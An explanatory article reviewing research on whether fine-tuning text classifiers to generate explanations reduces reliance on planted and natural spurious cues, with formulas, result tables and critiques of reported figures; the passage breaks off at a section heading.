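# Training text models to generate explanations as a defense against spurious cues

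## Spurious cues and models trained to explain their answers

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "offensive" and "not offensive" or "true" and "false". Developers usually build one by fine-tuning, in which a language model already trained on large amounts of text is trained further on labelled examples. The classifier can do well on test data from the same source and still fail elsewhere because it has learned to rely on a feature that happened to go with the label. One proposed defense is to fine-tune the model to write a short explanation along with each label. Studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether this works.

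Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to detect offensive social media posts. They selected training posts so that every offensive one mentioned a username, with its "@" sign, and no inoffensive one did. On a test set where the sign had no such link to the label, the model's accuracy was 42.6 percent, compared with 79.0 percent for the same model fine-tuned on an ordinary sample of posts. The model trained to write explanations did slightly worse, at 38.3 percent. The paper's opening illustration is therefore misleading for this cue, since it shows a model trained to write explanations correctly labeling a harmless remark about a Planet of the Apes film that the model trained without them calls offensive.

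The "@" sign is a *spurious cue*, a feature of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine the correct label. It is also a *planted cue*, because researchers created the correlation by choosing which examples to keep. A *natural cue* is already in the dataset, usually as a by-product of how people wrote or labelled the examples.

Many of the best-documented natural cues come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labelled neutral. For SNLI, a standard dataset of about 570,000 such pairs, crowd workers received an image caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true, and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language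 Inference Data*, found that the workers relied on a few habits. They often contradicted a caption by negating it or by saying that the people in it were asleep. For neutral hypotheses they often added a purpose, and for entailed ones they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". A simple word-counting classifier labelled 67.0 percent of the test set correctly from the hypothesis alone, compared with 34.3 percent for always guessing the most common label. Length was also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral. However, the words most predictive of a label are all fairly rare, so SNLI has many weak cues, unlike a dataset with a single planted cue that matches the label perfectly.

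Replacing crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on inference data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on another model's data than on SNLI, which suggests that different models produce similar cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (April 2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top hypothesis words for contradiction.

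Ordinary fine-tuning rewards all such cues because it adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss that depends only on the probability the model gives the correct label. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$. With two equally common labels, a model that can only guess has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, on each example. A model that switches its prediction on the "@" sign alone brings the loss close to zero, just as a model that had learned what offends people would, and the loss does not distinguish between them. Once the loss is near zero, the gradients that change the weights are near zero too, so little pushes the model toward learning the meaning of the posts. Weaker cues have the same effect on a smaller scale. For a model with no other information, a feature $F$ that shifts the odds of the label $Y$ lowers the best achievable average loss from the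 entropy $H(Y)$ to $H(Y \mid F)$. The difference is the mutual information of cue and label, and training pushes the model to use it unless other features already supply the same information.

### Three training targets and one loss

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) includes an inference example labeled entailment. The premise describes a man in an orange vest leaning over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that a man is touching a truck. A developer can turn this example into three target texts for the model to reproduce.

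| Form | Target text |
|---|---|
| Label only | entailment |
| Explanation-first | Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it. Answer: entailment |
| Label-first | entailment. Explanation: Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it. |

*Standard fine-tuning* trains a model on the label alone. *Explanation fine-tuning* trains it on the label and an explanation, in either order. Much of the literature calls this self-rationalization and calls the explanation a "rationale". The two central studies of the defense used different orders. Ludan and colleagues (2023) put the explanation first, using models with up to 175 billion parameters. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) put the label first because earlier work had found that this order gave better performance after fine-tuning. Its models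 had 140 to 774 million parameters.

Whatever the target, the loss has the same form. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each conditional on the input and on the tokens before it. For a target $t_1, \dots, t_n$ the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Now let $e$ be the explanation and $y$ the label. In the explanation-first order the sum groups into two terms that correspond to the factoring

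$$p(e, y \mid x) = p(e \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, e),$$

and in the label-first order into

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\; p(e \mid x, y).$$

By the chain rule of probability, these are two ways of writing the same quantity. The two orders differ at test time, when the model generates its output from left to right. An explanation-first model writes its own explanation $\hat e$ and then draws the label from $p(y \mid x, \hat e)$, so the explanation can change the label. A label-first model draws the label from $p(y \mid x)$ before writing any explanation, so a user could cut off the explanation without changing the label. Explanations can influence this model's labels only during training, when the gradient of $-\log p(e \mid x, y)$ changes the weights that also compute $p(y \mid x)$.

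Two features of this loss matter in practice. The first is proportion: a label takes up a token or two, while the standard explanations that Ross and colleagues used for commonsense questions average 29 tokens, so most terms of the sum concern the explanation. Camburu and colleagues corrected for this with an explicit weight,

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{explanation}},$$

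and got their best validation accuracy at $\alpha = 0.6$. Many later studies simply use the unweighted sum.

When the explanation comes first, the label term is conditioned on a human's explanation during training but on the model's own explanation at test time. Camburu and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the label from e-SNLI's human explanations alone, and it was right 96.83 percent of the time. So a good explanation makes the label easy to predict, and the label depends mostly on which explanation the model generates, which is governed by $p(e \mid x)$.

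### Where a gain could come from

If explanation fine-tuning does make a model rely less on a cue, the obvious possible cause is the content of the explanations. The sentence about the truck singles out leaning and touching, which the label depends on. Ludan and colleagues proposed the method because they expected such sentences to direct a model to the features people find relevant. The content could act through the model's weights whether the label comes before or after the explanation. If the label comes last, the content could also act through the text, which the model has already written when it predicts the label.

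Another possibility is that the extra supervision helps regardless of what the explanations contain. Training on each explanation token updates weights that the model also uses to predict the label, and almost any second task might keep the model from overfitting to the labels. Ross and colleagues state this as a regularization hypothesis, under which even explanations with little explanatory power should help. The hypothesis requires the two tasks to rely on shared information in the model's weights, but Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) point out in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that a large model might learn to label and to explain equally well without doing so.

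The last possible source of the gain is the length of the explanation. A language model performs additional computation for each token it generates, so an explanation-first model performs dozens of extra rounds before it outputs a label. Meaningless tokens would provide these rounds too. A label-first model outputs its label before the explanation and can't benefit from them, so any gain it shows must come from the explanation's content or from the added supervision.

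To tell these apart, researchers degrade the explanations in controlled ways. *Shuffled explanations* pair each training example with an explanation written for a different example. *Scrambled explanations* have their words in random order, and *filler tokens* lengthen the output without adding information.

### Origins and datasets

Explanation fine-tuning began as a way to make models interpretable. Camburu and colleagues wanted networks to justify their decisions in plain language, so they paid crowd workers to explain the label of every sentence pair in SNLI. The workers first highlighted the words they considered essential and then wrote a sentence that used at least half of them. The resulting dataset, e-SNLI, has one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. A manual check of 1,000 explanations found an error rate of 9.62 percent. The rate was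 about twice as high for entailment pairs, where workers tended to repeat the hypothesis.

Their first model, a pre-transformer recurrent network, predicted the label and then explained it. It reached 83.96 percent accuracy, against 84.01 for the same network without explanations, so learning to explain left accuracy almost unchanged. In a second design, one network wrote an explanation from the sentence pair, and another predicted the label from that explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.71 percent in the better version, but the share of correct explanations rose from about 35 to about 64 percent. Wiegreffe and colleagues call this second design a pipeline and use the term self-rationalizing for a single model that produces both outputs. An explanation-first model is not a pipeline in this sense, because it still has access to the original input when it predicts the label.

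*e-SNLI* also reports the experiment that best explains why researchers later hoped that training on explanations would defend against spurious cues. The team trained one network to write explanations and another of the same kind to predict labels, both from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test pairs, the labels were right 66 times, while the explanations scored a total of 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit. Natural cues can evidently be enough to predict a label without being enough to write a correct explanation. The gap between the scores somewhat exaggerates this difference, because a blind guess at one of three labels is right a third of the time and a blind guess at a sentence almost never is. More important, the experiment does not show whether a model that has learned to explain stops using the cue when it picks the label.

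In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) made the method easy to apply, with no change to the model's architecture or loss. They used T5, a Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another. They put the word "explain" before the input and appended the explanation to the label in the target, so that a film review might yield "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Their aim was again interpretability, and they warned that the model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" unrelated to how it reached the label.

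Tests of the defense need datasets with human explanations, and five of these recur:

- **e-SNLI**, as above. Ross and colleagues keep its three labels, while Ludan and colleagues merge neutral and contradiction into "not entailed".
- **CREAK**. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CREAK*, collected about 13,000 claims about well-known people and things, each true or false, such as the claim that Harry Potter can teach classes on flying a broomstick. The workers who wrote the claims also wrote down why they were true or false. Only 14 words in a vocabulary of 13,000 had a detectable link to a label ("and" to true, "not" and "only" to false), so natural cues are scarce.
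- **ComVE**. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 4*, assembled 11,997 pairs of nearly identical sentences of which one makes no sense: someone puts a turkey into a fridge, or an elephant. The explanations cover only the nonsensical sentence (an elephant is much bigger than a fridge).
- **SBIC**, the source of the "@" example. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, gathered 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, with judgments of offensiveness and short statements of the stereotype that a post implies.
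- **ECQA**, which adds explanations to multiple-choice commonsense questions with five options, for instance where to get a dog. Its "positive" explanations argue for the right answer, its "negative" ones against the wrong answers, and its "freeflow" ones do both in a single paragraph.

In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) converted SBIC into a set of explanations, using rules that turn a target group and a stereotype into a sentence. Every inoffensive post received the same explanation: "This post does not imply anything offensive." That sentence only restates the label, so it cannot direct a model to anything in the post. SBIC is therefore a weaker test of explanatory content than CREAK or e-SNLI.

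### Measuring reliance on a cue

With a planted cue, the experimenter can train the same model twice, on data with the cue and on data without it, and compare the two versions on the same ordinary test set. The *accuracy drop* is the accuracy after training with the cue minus the accuracy after training without it. For GPT-3 under standard fine-tuning with the "@" sign as the cue, it is 42.6 − 79.0 = −36.4 points. A value nearer zero means that the cue did less damage, but the value can also be near zero because the model performs poorly even without the cue. When Ludan and colleagues fine-tuned the small T5-base model on ComVE with explanations, it scored 49.8 percent without a cue and an average of 50.1 percent with one. The task has two options, so both scores are about what guessing would achieve.

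They therefore report a second number, the *prediction-cue correlation*, which is the Matthews correlation coefficient between the model's predicted label and the presence of the cue. Suppose a test set has 100 posts with an "@" sign and 100 without, and the model's predictions are as follows.

| | Predicted offensive | Predicted not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| "@" present | 80 | 20 |
| "@" absent | 30 | 70 |

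The coefficient is the difference between the two diagonal products, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

$$\frac{80 \cdot 70 - 20 \cdot 30}{\sqrt{100 \cdot 100 \cdot 110 \cdot 90}} = \frac{5000}{9950} \approx 0.50.$$

The correlation between the predictions and the cue would be zero with 50 posts in every cell, and 1 if the predictions always followed the "@" sign. In the actual "@" experiment, it was 0.991 after standard fine-tuning and 0.915 after explanation fine-tuning. This is the more direct measure of reliance because its formula doesn't use the correct labels. A strongly negative value also indicates reliance, in the opposite direction. Zero is the right target only if the cue and label are unrelated in the test data. One of the planted cues in SBIC, membership in a cluster of similar posts, had a correlation of 0.378 with the label in an ordinary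 sample, so a perfect classifier's predictions would have about the same correlation with the cue.

Neither measure works in this form for natural cues, because every version of the dataset contains them. Researchers instead test models on examples where the cue points to the wrong label. Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair *easy* if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and *hard* if it did not. The best of the three inference models they retrained scored 93.4 percent on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7 percent on the hard ones.

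Ross and colleagues use that hard set and also build their own split from word statistics. For a word that occurs in $n$ training examples, of which a share $\hat p$ carry a given label, they compute how far $\hat p$ lies from the share $p_0$ expected if word and label were unrelated:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}.$$

Any feature with $z$ above 2 counts as a cue. The word "sleeping" scores 80.68 for contradiction. The highest score is 140.16, for the link between entailment and a premise that contains at least 80 percent of the hypothesis's tokens. Since $z$ grows with the square root of $n$, even a slight skew can pass the threshold in a dataset as large as SNLI, which has 3,496 cues. The commonsense questions have 43. A test example is hard if all its cues point away from the correct label and easy if they all point toward it. Examples with mixed cues are excluded. That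 leaves 76 easy and 333 hard inference pairs, so each easy pair accounts for 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on the easy set. The study reports accuracy on the hard examples and the difference in accuracy between easy and hard ones. A smaller difference suggests less reliance on cues, though hard pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to cues.

Challenge sets are test sets that experts write so that a particular shortcut fails. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS to target three such shortcuts, including the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. For example, the premise "The nurse was thanked by the pilot" contains every word of the hypothesis "The nurse thanked the pilot" but does not entail it. Models that scored well on ordinary inference data did very poorly on HANS. In the experiments of Ross and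 colleagues, one model fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled pairs scored 50.18 percent on HANS, which is about chance, so a harmful treatment could hardly lower its score.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) introduced counterfactually edited data, which consists of existing examples changed just enough to change the label. If an editor revises only the premise, the same hypothesis appears once with each of two labels, so a cue in the hypothesis no longer predicts the label. A model trained on 500,000 original SNLI pairs scored 90.4 percent on original test pairs, 74.3 percent on pairs with a revised hypothesis and 54.3 percent on pairs with a revised premise. HANS and edited data measure rather different things. Across all their inference experiments, Ross and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.271 between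 the effects of explanation fine-tuning on the two.

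## The case that explanations protect against planted cues

The best evidence for the defense comes from the same study as the "@" experiment. Ludan and colleagues also planted four other cues in each of four datasets. In 12 of the 16 combinations, GPT-3 was more accurate when trained to write explanations than when trained only to label. Averaged over the four cues, the gain was 10 points on CREAK and 13 on e-SNLI.

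### How the researchers planted the cues

In the e-SNLI experiment with length as the cue, the researchers kept 500 long pairs with entailment and 500 short pairs without it from the training data, so length matched the label in all 1,000 examples. They also drew an ordinary training set of 1,000 examples and a test set of 500, both without regard to length. Each set has equal numbers of the two labels, so a model that follows a cue unrelated to the label gets about half of the test set right, which is no better than guessing.

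The four shared cues are yes-or-no properties that a program can check in any text. An input has the length cue if it has more characters than the median training input, the present-tense cue if its first verb is in the present tense, and the plural-noun cue if its first noun is plural. For the embedding-cluster cue, the researchers used Sentence-BERT, which turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, and ran a clustering algorithm that divided the inputs into two groups based on these numbers. Inputs in one arbitrarily chosen group have the cue. Someone reading the training data might notice that all the entailed pairs were long, but would be much less likely to notice that they all belonged to one of these groups.

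The method would be most useful against hidden cues of this kind, because developers can use it without knowing what the cue is. They train on the same explanations whether the cue is length, tense or something nobody has spotted.

For each training set, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 once on the labels alone and once with human-written explanations placed before the labels. Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, scored between 47.6 and 57.0 percent on the four tasks with no examples, and between 79.0 and 97.0 percent after standard fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary examples. A model that learns most of a task from 1,000 examples could learn a cue from them instead.

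In the study, one training method counts as more robust to a cue than another only if its accuracy falls less and its predictions also correlate less with the cue.

### One cue in full

The embedding cluster in e-SNLI produced one of the clearest results. In an ordinary training sample, the correlation between cluster and label was only 0.062, so knowing the cluster hardly helps anyone predict entailment. In the filtered training set, every entailed pair came from one cluster and every other pair from the other. Training Davinci with both methods on both sets gives four models:

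| | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy drop | Prediction-cue correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 91.6 | 70.6 | −21.0 | 0.595 |
| Explanation fine-tuning | 89.2 | 89.2 | 0.0 | 0.147 |

The standard model labelled 458 of the 500 test pairs correctly after training on ordinary data, and 353 after training on data with the cue. The explanation model labelled 446 correctly in both cases, 12 fewer than the standard model when the training data had no cue and 93 more when it did.

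The correlations show that the standard model's errors followed the cue. If the two clusters are about equally common in the test set and each model predicts each label about equally often, a correlation of 0.595 means that the standard model predicted entailment for about 80 percent of the pairs in the cue's cluster and about 20 percent of the rest. For the explanation model, with a correlation of 0.147, the shares are about 57 and 43 percent, so it still leaned toward the cue, but much less.

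### Results on the four datasets

The next table shows the study's reported results for Davinci, averaged over the four shared cues. Each cell gives the number for standard fine-tuning first, then the number for explanation fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Accuracy without a cue | Accuracy with a cue | Accuracy drop | Prediction-cue correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0, 95.6 | 91.9, 91.7 | −5.1, −3.9 | 0.140, 0.095 |
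| CREAK | 84.2, 85.0 | 69.1, 79.1 | −15.1, −6.0 | 0.540, 0.232 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6, 89.2 | 71.4, 84.4 | −20.3, −4.9 | 0.494, 0.179 |
| SBIC | 79.0, 75.0 | 67.9, 70.4 | −11.2, −4.7 | 0.363, 0.161 |

On CREAK and e-SNLI, explanation fine-tuning did better than standard fine-tuning for every cue on both measures. The largest gain was on CREAK with the length cue, where accuracy was 80.2 percent with explanations and 60.4 percent without them, and the correlation was 0.325 with explanations and 0.847 without them. Across all four datasets, the explanation model met both parts of the criterion in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and cue. The two exceptions were sentence length and plural nouns in ComVE, where standard fine-tuning had lost little accuracy (5.6 and 0.2 points).

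In the abstract, Ludan and colleagues summarize these results as improvements in the accuracy drop: 1.2 points on ComVE, 9.1 on CREAK, 15.4 on e-SNLI and 6.5 on SBIC. These numbers overstate what a user would gain. Write $S$ for the accuracy of the standard model and $E$ for that of the explanation model, each with or without a cue in training. The improvement in the accuracy drop is then

$$(E_{\text{cue}} - E_{\text{none}}) - (S_{\text{cue}} - S_{\text{none}}) = (E_{\text{cue}} - S_{\text{cue}}) + (S_{\text{none}} - E_{\text{none}}).$$

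The first term on the right is how much explanations raise accuracy when there is a cue. The second is how much they reduce it when there is none, and the formula counts this loss as an improvement. On SBIC, the 6.5-point improvement combines a gain of 2.5 points with a cue and a loss of 4.0 without one. On ComVE, explanations lowered accuracy by 0.2 points with a cue and 1.4 without one, yet the formula gives an improvement of 1.2. Leaving out the second term makes little difference on the other two datasets, where explanations raised accuracy with a cue by 10.0 points on CREAK and 13.0 on e-SNLI.

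On SBIC, the explanation model scored 80.6 percent after training on data with the plural-noun cue, but only 75.0 percent after training on ordinary data. A planted cue should not make a classifier better, so the ordinary run's score was probably low by chance. That run is the baseline for all four of the explanation model's accuracy drops on SBIC, so the drops probably look smaller than they should.

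The correlations on SBIC also need a different baseline. For the embedding cluster, explanation fine-tuning lowered the correlation only from 0.430 to 0.363, but this cue is informative on SBIC, so even a perfect classifier would have a correlation about that high. The explanation model's accuracy was still only 71.8 percent, so most of its remaining errors must have had a cause other than this cue.

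### Where the method helps

Ludan and colleagues argue that CREAK and e-SNLI benefited much more than ComVE and SBIC because explanations help most when a model would otherwise rely heavily on the cue. In the combinations where the explanation model was more accurate, the standard model's correlation with the cue averaged 0.470, and in the others it averaged 0.128. If the standard model hardly uses the cue, there is little to correct, and learning to explain may only make the model worse at predicting labels, as it does on ordinary data, because every weight update has to serve two goals.

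The results fit this account fairly well. Over the 16 combinations, the correlation between the standard model's reliance on the cue and the accuracy gained from explanations is about 0.68. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a model can only regain accuracy it has lost. The account is also hard to use in practice, because a developer has to know what the cue is to measure how heavily a model relies on it, and the method's main attraction was that it didn't require this knowledge.

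The researchers also tested one cue designed for each dataset to resemble cues that might occur there naturally. In ComVE, the cue was present if the first word that differed between the two sentences was a noun. In CREAK, the cue was above-median perplexity, where perplexity measures how badly the older model GPT-2 predicts a text. In e-SNLI, it was a word such as "woman", "girl" or "lady" in the premise, and in SBIC it was the "@" sign.

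| Dataset and cue | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, explanation | Correlation, standard | Correlation, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE, noun | 93.6 | 90.4 | 0.055 | 0.097 |
| CREAK, perplexity | 80.5 | 79.0 | 0.112 | −0.026 |
| e-SNLI, female words | 55.8 | 86.6 | 0.684 | 0.080 |
| SBIC, "@" sign | 42.6 | 38.3 | 0.991 | 0.915 |

Accuracy rose on only one of the four datasets, but that gain of 30.8 points is the largest in the study. The standard model was close to guessing after it had learned to associate sentences about women with entailment, while the explanation model lost only 2.6 points compared with training on ordinary data. The small losses on ComVE and CREAK are expected under the researchers' account, because standard fine-tuning barely picked up those cues.

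The "@" sign contradicts the pattern that explanations help more when standard fine-tuning relies more on a cue. Standard fine-tuning relied on the "@" sign more than on any other cue in the study, yet explanations lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Both models scored below 50 percent because they almost always followed the sign, and offensive posts seem to mention usernames slightly less often than inoffensive ones. Including the four dataset-specific cues lowers the correlation between reliance and gain from 0.68 to about 0.48.

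Ludan and colleagues suggest that the "@" sign is an exception because it is so shallow that the model needs to detect only a single token. That may be part of the reason, but the words for women in e-SNLI are nearly as easy to detect, and explanations removed almost all of the model's reliance on them. The dataset seems at least as likely a cause. The length cue, which doesn't depend on a single token, also severely reduced accuracy on SBIC, where explanations raised it only from 50.4 to 53.4 percent. On CREAK, the explanation model's accuracy with the same cue was 80.2 percent.

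One possible reason is the formulaic wording of SBIC's explanations. Besides the fixed sentence for inoffensive posts, Marasović and colleagues assigned "This post is a personal attack" to every post that targets an individual. For attacks on a group, they filled in a template to produce sentences such as "This post is offensive because it implies that women can't drive". A model trained on such sentences has to classify the post as offensive or not before generating anything specific about it, and it can rely on the "@" sign to do so, just as a model trained without explanations can. Planting a single-token cue in CREAK or e-SNLI would show whether the shallow cue or the formulaic explanations are responsible, but the study did not test this.

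### Model size and the cost without a cue

The researchers ran the same 16 combinations on Ada, Babbage and Curie, the three smaller GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered at the time. The following averages, calculated from the individual accuracies in the paper, cover all datasets and shared cues.

| Model | Accuracy with a cue, standard | Accuracy with a cue, explanation | Gain | Cost without a cue | Correlation |
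|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 56.0 | 57.8 | 1.8 | 13.2 | 0.73 to 0.61 |
| Babbage | 58.7 | 63.8 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 0.68 to 0.51 |
| Curie | 64.6 | 73.0 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 0.56 to 0.33 |
| Davinci | 75.2 | 81.5 | 6.3 | 1.75 | 0.38 to 0.17 |

Explanations lowered the average correlation at every model size, and the gain in accuracy grew from Ada to Curie. In the abstract, Ludan and colleagues report "greater gains for larger models", but the gain did not grow again from Curie to Davinci. They also put Curie's gain at 95 percent of Davinci's, but based on the individual results, it is about a third higher than Davinci's. Curie's lead comes entirely from ComVE, where it relied heavily on the cues (an average correlation of 0.633 after standard fine-tuning) and gained 13.7 points from explanations, while Davinci hardly relied on them and gained nothing. Without ComVE, Davinci's average gain is 8.5 points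 and Curie's is 6.7.

The accuracy loss from explanation fine-tuning on ordinary data shrinks steadily with model size, from 13.2 points for Ada to 1.75 for Davinci. Ada lost the most on ComVE, where its accuracy fell from 79.2 to 52.4 percent. Like T5-base on the same dataset, it then had little accuracy left to lose to a cue, and its average drop was only 1.3 points, compared with 29.9 for standard fine-tuning. Across all four datasets, explanations reduced the drop caused by cues by an average of 15 points for Ada and 8 for Davinci, although Ada gained almost no accuracy from them.

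Ludan and colleagues attribute the trend to the quality of the explanations, which small models have difficulty generating. Marasović and colleagues provide independent evidence that larger models generate better explanations. They had people rate, from 0 to 100, how well generated explanations justified the answers. The average rating was 14.8 points higher for the 3-billion-parameter version of a question-answering model than for its base version. This does not establish that better explanations made the larger GPT-3 models resist cues, because larger models differ in many other ways.

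A developer may not know whether the training data contain a strong cue. If the gains and losses in the table apply, explanation fine-tuning raises expected accuracy with Davinci when the probability of such a cue is above about 22 percent, since $1.75 / (1.75 + 6.3) \approx 0.22$. The threshold is about 38 percent for Curie and 88 percent for Ada. These figures assume a cue that matches the label perfectly, as all the cues in the main experiments do. Ludan and colleagues name this as a limitation and point out that real datasets may contain many weak cues instead of a single strong one.

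The sizes of the three smaller models are uncertain. Ludan and colleagues list them as 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. OpenAI had not published the figures, so the research group EleutherAI ran the models on standard benchmarks and compared their scores with those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. It estimated 350 million parameters for Ada, 1.3 billion for Babbage and 6.7 billion for Curie. Ada, for instance, scored 43.4 percent on a sentence-completion test, close to the 43.6 percent for the 350-million-parameter model in OpenAI's paper. If these estimates are right, Curie achieved its gain with about a twenty-sixth of Davinci's parameters, which makes the method look more promising for models of moderate size. The same experiments gave considerably worse results on the even smaller models T5 and BART.

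### Explanations written by the model

Most datasets have labels but no explanations, and paying people to write thousands of them is expensive. Ludan and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-3 could write the training explanations itself. They started with a pool of ten training examples that had human explanations. They put these into a prompt, added a new training example and its correct label, and had GPT-3 (Davinci) write an explanation for it. They then added the newly explained example to the pool, and for each further example they drew ten from the pool at random to use in the prompt. The model wrote 990 of the final 1,000 explanations this way. The researchers used a fairly high sampling temperature (0.9) so that the explanations would vary.

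They then fine-tuned Davinci on these explanations. Averaged over the four shared cues, accuracy was 8.3 points higher than after standard fine-tuning on CREAK and 10.1 points higher on e-SNLI. Human explanations had raised accuracy by 10.0 and 13.1 points, so the model's own explanations gave roughly 80 percent of the benefit. This is perhaps the study's most useful result, because people need to write only ten explanations per dataset.

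It is also somewhat surprising because people rated GPT-3's explanations well below human ones at the time. In the ratings by Marasović and colleagues, GPT-3's explanations averaged about 51 out of 100 and human ones 76. Davinci had an easier task here because it was given the correct label and only had to justify it. The explanations also may not have needed to be very good, since even shuffled explanations kept about a quarter of the gain in a control experiment.

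The effect on reliance was less even. The average correlation with the cue fell by 0.347 on CREAK, slightly more than with human explanations (0.308), while on e-SNLI it fell by 0.223 instead of 0.316. For CREAK, an earlier version of the paper has the results for each cue:

| Cue in CREAK | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, human explanations | Accuracy, model's explanations | Correlation, human explanations | Correlation, model's explanations |
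|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 60.4 | 80.2 | 78.6 | 0.325 | 0.045 |
| Present tense | 74.6 | 80.2 | 77.2 | 0.146 | 0.167 |
| Embedding cluster | 69.2 | 78.6 | 73.0 | 0.288 | 0.429 |
| Plural noun | 72.2 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 0.170 | 0.129 |

The lower average correlation on CREAK comes almost entirely from sentence length. On the embedding cluster, the cue a developer would be least likely to find by reading, the model's own explanations recovered 3.8 points of accuracy, compared with 9.4 for human-written ones. In the version that tested the idea only on CREAK, Ludan and colleagues wrote that the method works "equally well" with model-written explanations. In the published abstract, they say it "also works well" with them, which fits the results better.

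### Repeated runs and conflicting figures

Ludan and colleagues report no error bars and no repeated runs with different random seeds. The paper does contain some accidental repeats, however, because several of its experiments include a setting that also appears in the main results. Two of them involve Davinci on e-SNLI with a perfect planted cue:

| Cue | Source of the figures | Standard | Explanation | Gain |
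|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding cluster | Main results | 70.6 | 89.2 | 18.6 |
| Embedding cluster | Experiment on cue strength | 61.4 | 79.8 | 18.4 |
| Present tense | Main results | 76.0 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| Present tense | Experiment with shuffled explanations | 85.8 | 88.0 | 2.2 |

For the embedding cluster, both accuracies are about nine points lower in the second pair of runs. Chance in choosing the test examples is unlikely to explain this, because even if the second pair used a new test set, the standard error of the difference between 70.6 and 61.4 percent on 500 examples each would be about 3 points. Something in the training must have differed, perhaps which 1,000 examples were used. The gap between the two methods stayed almost the same, so this cue still supports the same conclusion. For the present-tense cue, however, the gap shrank from 10.6 points to 2.2.

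The gain in a single combination can therefore easily be off by several points, so the averages for ComVE (−0.2) and SBIC (2.5) are indistinguishable from zero. Errors of that size don't explain the results on CREAK and e-SNLI, where all eight gains are positive and the smallest is 5.0 points. If explanations made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, all eight would favor explanations about once in 256 tries.

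The correlations also vary from run to run. The researchers' public code, which taidnguyen released as *Explanation-based Finetuning*, includes sample output from the evaluation program that seems to belong to the explanation model for e-SNLI with the present-tense cue. Its accuracy is 86.4 percent, one test example short of the 86.6 percent in the main results, but its correlation with the cue is 0.205 instead of 0.055. Models with nearly the same accuracy can evidently differ noticeably in how much they rely on a cue. The code's instructions list no option for setting a random seed.

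Some of the paper's numbers contradict each other. The improvement in CREAK's accuracy drop is 9.1 points in the abstract but 11.3 in the discussion of the results, and the results table supports 9.1. For 11.3 to be right, the explanation model would have to average 81.2 percent on CREAK, but the table has 79.1. The overall gain of 6.85 points that Ludan and colleagues report for Davinci seems to use the same outdated average, since the individual results come to 6.3.

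A discrepancy in the SBIC results matters more for judging reliance on the cue. The main table gives an average correlation with the cue of 0.161 after explanation fine-tuning, but the four values behind it average 0.287. The outlier is sentence length, at 0.670. An appendix table gives 0.166 for that model and 0.670 for one trained on 4,000 examples. Using 0.166 reproduces the printed average, so the main table probably contains a value from the wrong run. If so, explanations reduced the average correlation on SBIC by about 0.20, as the paper reports. If 0.670 is correct, the reduction was less than 0.09.

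Repeating the experiments would have settled most of this cheaply. The researchers estimated that training and testing one Davinci model cost about $6 without explanations and $8 with them, so a second run of all 40 models in the main comparison would have cost roughly $280. The experiments can no longer be repeated with the original models. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would withdraw Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci on January 4, 2024, and that customers would have to train replacements for their fine-tuned versions on newer models.

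## The case that explanations fail or harm with natural cues

The planted cues in the GPT-3 experiments matched the label in every training example. Natural cues are weaker and far more numerous, and the evidence that the defense works against them is much worse. Ross and colleagues found that training small models to explain their labels often lowered accuracy on the examples where natural cues mislead. With 10,000 training pairs, explanations lowered the accuracy of BART-base, a model with 140 million parameters, by 0.9 points on the ordinary SNLI test set and by 4.5 points on the pairs whose cues all point to a wrong label. Several models gained accuracy on such pairs with only 1,000 training examples, but these gains faded or turned into losses as the training set grew.

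### The models and the cues

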